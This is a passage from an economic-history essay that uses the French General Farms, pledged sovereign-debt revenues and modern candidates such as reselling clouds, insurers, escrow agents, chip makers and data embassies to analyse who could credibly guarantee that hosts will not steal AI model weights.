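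From 1661, a single cartel, the Company of General Farms, took over most of the business of buying the right to collect the French Crown's taxes. The real value of its payments for this right rose fourfold by 1675, although neither trade nor tax rates had grown much. In the eighteenth century, the Company collected about 40 percent of the Crown's taxes and lent it large sums. It also repaid some of the king's debts to others by issuing its own notes, so the public was trusting the Company instead of the king.

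The Company tolerated missed payments in 1759, 1761 and 1770, when the treasury was under severe strain. But in October 1783 a finance minister canceled its contract, and holders of 30 million livres of its notes demanded their money. The Company refused to pay them, and 30 of its members explained to Louis XVI what a default would do to his finances. Within a week, the king had dismissed the minister and restored the contract.

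A guarantor of model weights would need to distinguish theft from bad luck in the same way. It would also have to be hard to divide. The Crown could have bribed a few of the Company's members to break ranks, so the Company limited its voting members to 40 to 60 and raised extra capital from silent investors, including the king.

The arrangement became very costly. The Company's profits averaged 19 percent and reached 37 percent in some years. It paid ministers large bribes, and its members helped to drive out Turgot, a minister who had begun to audit it. His successor Necker could reduce its membership only by buying out 20 members for 1.56 million livres each. France could not reform its taxes without weakening the company that made its debts credible, and Johnson considers this one of the origins of the financial crisis that preceded the Revolution. Between 1745 and 1789, France still paid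 about 3 percentage points more interest than Britain on similar short-term debt.

Developers could face a milder version of this problem. If they all relied on one chip maker to vouch for their hosts, that company could charge a high price for its chips and would have little reason to welcome a standard that made a rival's chips as easy to trust.

### Pledges that nobody could seize

Between 1849 and 1875, many governments that borrowed in London pledged particular revenues to their lenders, such as customs duties or Peru's income from guano (seabird droppings sold as fertilizer). The lenders could not seize these revenues. In 1869 an English judge refused to let a bondholder claim Peruvian guano that was already in London, because it belonged to a foreign state.

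The pledges were still worth something. *The Puzzle of Sovereign Debt Collateral* (Flandreau, Pietrosanti and Schuster, 2022) found that bonds with a pledge yielded about 1 percentage point less than the same country's other bonds. Prices hardly moved after the 1869 ruling, so investors had probably never expected to seize anything. An earlier version, *Why do Sovereign Borrowers Post Collateral?* (Flandreau, Pietrosanti and Schuster, 2021), used data on 117 bonds.

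They argue that a pledge gave lenders something specific to watch. The lenders' agent in a port could compare the government's customs figures with what ships' captains and crews told him, and report a shortfall before the government missed a payment. Governments that were slow to publish their accounts used pledges more often. Those with a prestigious underwriter needed them less, because the bank supplied the information itself.

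This matters even more for model weights, because a developer may never learn that someone has copied its model, whereas a lender always finds out about a missed payment. The closest equivalent to the agent in the port would be an outside company that measures how much data leaves the building and reports directly to the developer.

Such a company would have to answer for its figures. In 1872 *The Economist* warned that a prospectus for a Honduran loan contained doctored information about the pledge, and the loan collapsed. The London Stock Exchange responded by making financial intermediaries personally and criminally liable for false information about pledges, rather than banning pledges.

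### What a guarantor needs

A useful guarantor would lose more by ignoring a breach than anyone could pay it to do so, and it can both detect and punish breaches. The Rothschilds had a great deal to lose and could shut a government out of the best market for its bonds. The city of Paris could see every missed payment but could do nothing about them.

Suppose that a provider offers to share the proceeds of a theft with its guarantor in return for silence. Together they gain G. If someone exposes them, the provider loses L and the guarantor loses R, so the plot is unprofitable when

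p × (L + R) > G.

In the earlier example of secretly studying a rival's weights, R must be more than $13.3 billion, the same gap that damages or a bond would have to fill. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the guarantor would have to earn over $1.3 billion a year from being trusted, and few companies do. Flandreau and Flores similarly argue that the leading banks of the 1820s were careful partly because they had little competition, and so had large profits to protect.

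A guarantor that is sure to report any theft it notices needs much less at stake if it can see what others can't. Like an auditor, it would need only a 2.1 percent chance of noticing the theft in this example to deter it.

A guarantor that compensates the developer must also recover the money from the provider or withhold something the provider needs. Otherwise, the provider keeps what it stole and loses nothing.

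### Modern candidates

Of the five candidates in the table, only the chip maker already helps protect model weights in this way. The other four do similar work for software, government records or rent, and would need new contracts or treaties to cover weights.

| Guarantor | Has enough to lose | Can see a theft | Can punish one | Present use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud that resells a smaller one's machines | Yes | In part | Yes, by leaving | Resells computing and guarantees rent |
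| Insurer or surety | Up to the policy limit | Only through inspections | A surety can recover its money | Cyberattacks, construction |
| Escrow agent | Little | No | Yes, by paying out a deposit | Money and source code |
| Chip maker | Yes | Some software tampering | Yes, in principle | Signs statements about machines that hold weights |
| Host state bound by treaty | Varies | In part | Yes, under its own laws | Government data |

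Large clouds already rent machines from smaller ones. Microsoft agreed in 2025 to buy $17.4 billion of computing from Nebius, and accounted for 62 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. A small host that depends this heavily on one customer has good reason to fear losing that customer. The large cloud also has a lot to lose. In the earlier example of a provider with many ordinary customers, losing a tenth of their business would cost the provider $30 billion, well over the $13.3 billion required.

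Google has lent its credibility to a smaller company in much the way the Rothschilds did. In August 2025 it guaranteed $3.2 billion of the rent that the cloud company Fluidstack owed to TeraWulf, a data center owner, in return for the right to buy about 14 percent of TeraWulf. TeraWulf's lenders could then rely on Google's credit instead of Fluidstack's. A promise not to copy weights would be much harder to guarantee, because a breach is harder to detect than missed rent.

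A reselling cloud can also be a worse custodian than the company it vouches for, because it may compete with the developer. Microsoft and Google have leading models of their own, while Nebius does not. The large cloud can monitor the small host closely only if it controls the software on the machines, and that control also lets it read the weights unless confidential computing prevents it. The arrangement is therefore better at making a small host careful than at protecting a developer from a rival.

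An insurer would inspect a data center before covering it, and could charge careless hosts more. Suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance each year of losing its weights and wants to be paid $5.93 billion if that happens, about what Anthropic spent on research computing in the first half of 2026. The expected payout would be about $119 million a year. The developer could afford that, but would have more trouble finding an insurer, because all the cyber insurance sold worldwide in 2024 brought in only about $15 billion in premiums, and the usual policies exclude the value of stolen trade secrets.

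Insurance has a worse flaw when theft is easy to hide. The insurer wants to prevent a theft, but once one has happened, it saves $5.93 billion if nobody finds out, so it has no reason to look very hard. A policy could reduce this problem by having someone other than the insurer do the inspections.

A surety would suit the purpose better. Surety companies guarantee, for example, that a builder will finish a job. If the builder abandons it, the surety pays for the work and then recovers the money from the builder. A surety that guaranteed a host's promise would pay the developer quickly and then seek repayment from the host, so the host would still bear the loss. But sureties usually judge whether a company can do a job, and have less experience judging whether its executives will steal.

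An escrow agent can carry out the punishment by holding the bond described earlier and paying it out when an arbitrator orders it to, but it cannot tell whether anybody copied the weights. It needs only a modest reputation for this role, because missing money is easy to notice. Escrow companies have long held software makers' source code for customers who fear that the makers will go bankrupt. An agent that held the keys to encrypted weights would need far more trust, because it could secretly copy the keys.

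The chip maker's signature is a real but narrow guarantee, because it does not cover physical attacks by the host's own staff. In this respect NVIDIA is closer to Barings selling the Buenos Aires loan than to the Rothschilds supporting Naples. NVIDIA could do more by threatening to stop supplying any host that tampered with its chips, which would frighten almost every provider while chips are scarce. But it would lose money by carrying out the threat, because the hosts are its customers and it owns part of some of them, including CoreWeave. However, it also agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which gives it some interest in protecting a model developer's weights.

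No private guarantor can stop a government from ordering a host to hand over weights, but a treaty might. In 2017 Estonia and Luxembourg agreed to create a "data embassy", a set of Estonian servers in a data center in Betzdorf, Luxembourg. Estonia keeps copies of important state records there so that its government can carry on after an invasion or a major cyberattack. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the rooms without Estonia's permission, and they may not search or seize what is inside. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

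Later proposals would extend the idea to private customers. Bahrain decreed in 2018 that the data of foreign cloud customers could stay under the law of their home countries. A draft law that Saudi Arabia published in April 2025 included a similar arrangement for approved foreign states. Either could in principle cover model weights.

A data embassy would not protect an American developer from its own government, and might make an American order easier to enforce abroad. It also restrains the host state more than the people who run the data center. Estonia reduces the risk from those people by owning its servers, but a developer that rents from a provider does not own the servers it uses.

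The host state may itself break the agreement, leaving the developer in the position of James I's lenders. Luxembourg has strong reasons to keep its word, since it earns money from storing other people's data and, like Estonia, belongs to the European Union and NATO. A developer in a country with fewer such ties would have to persuade its own government to retaliate.
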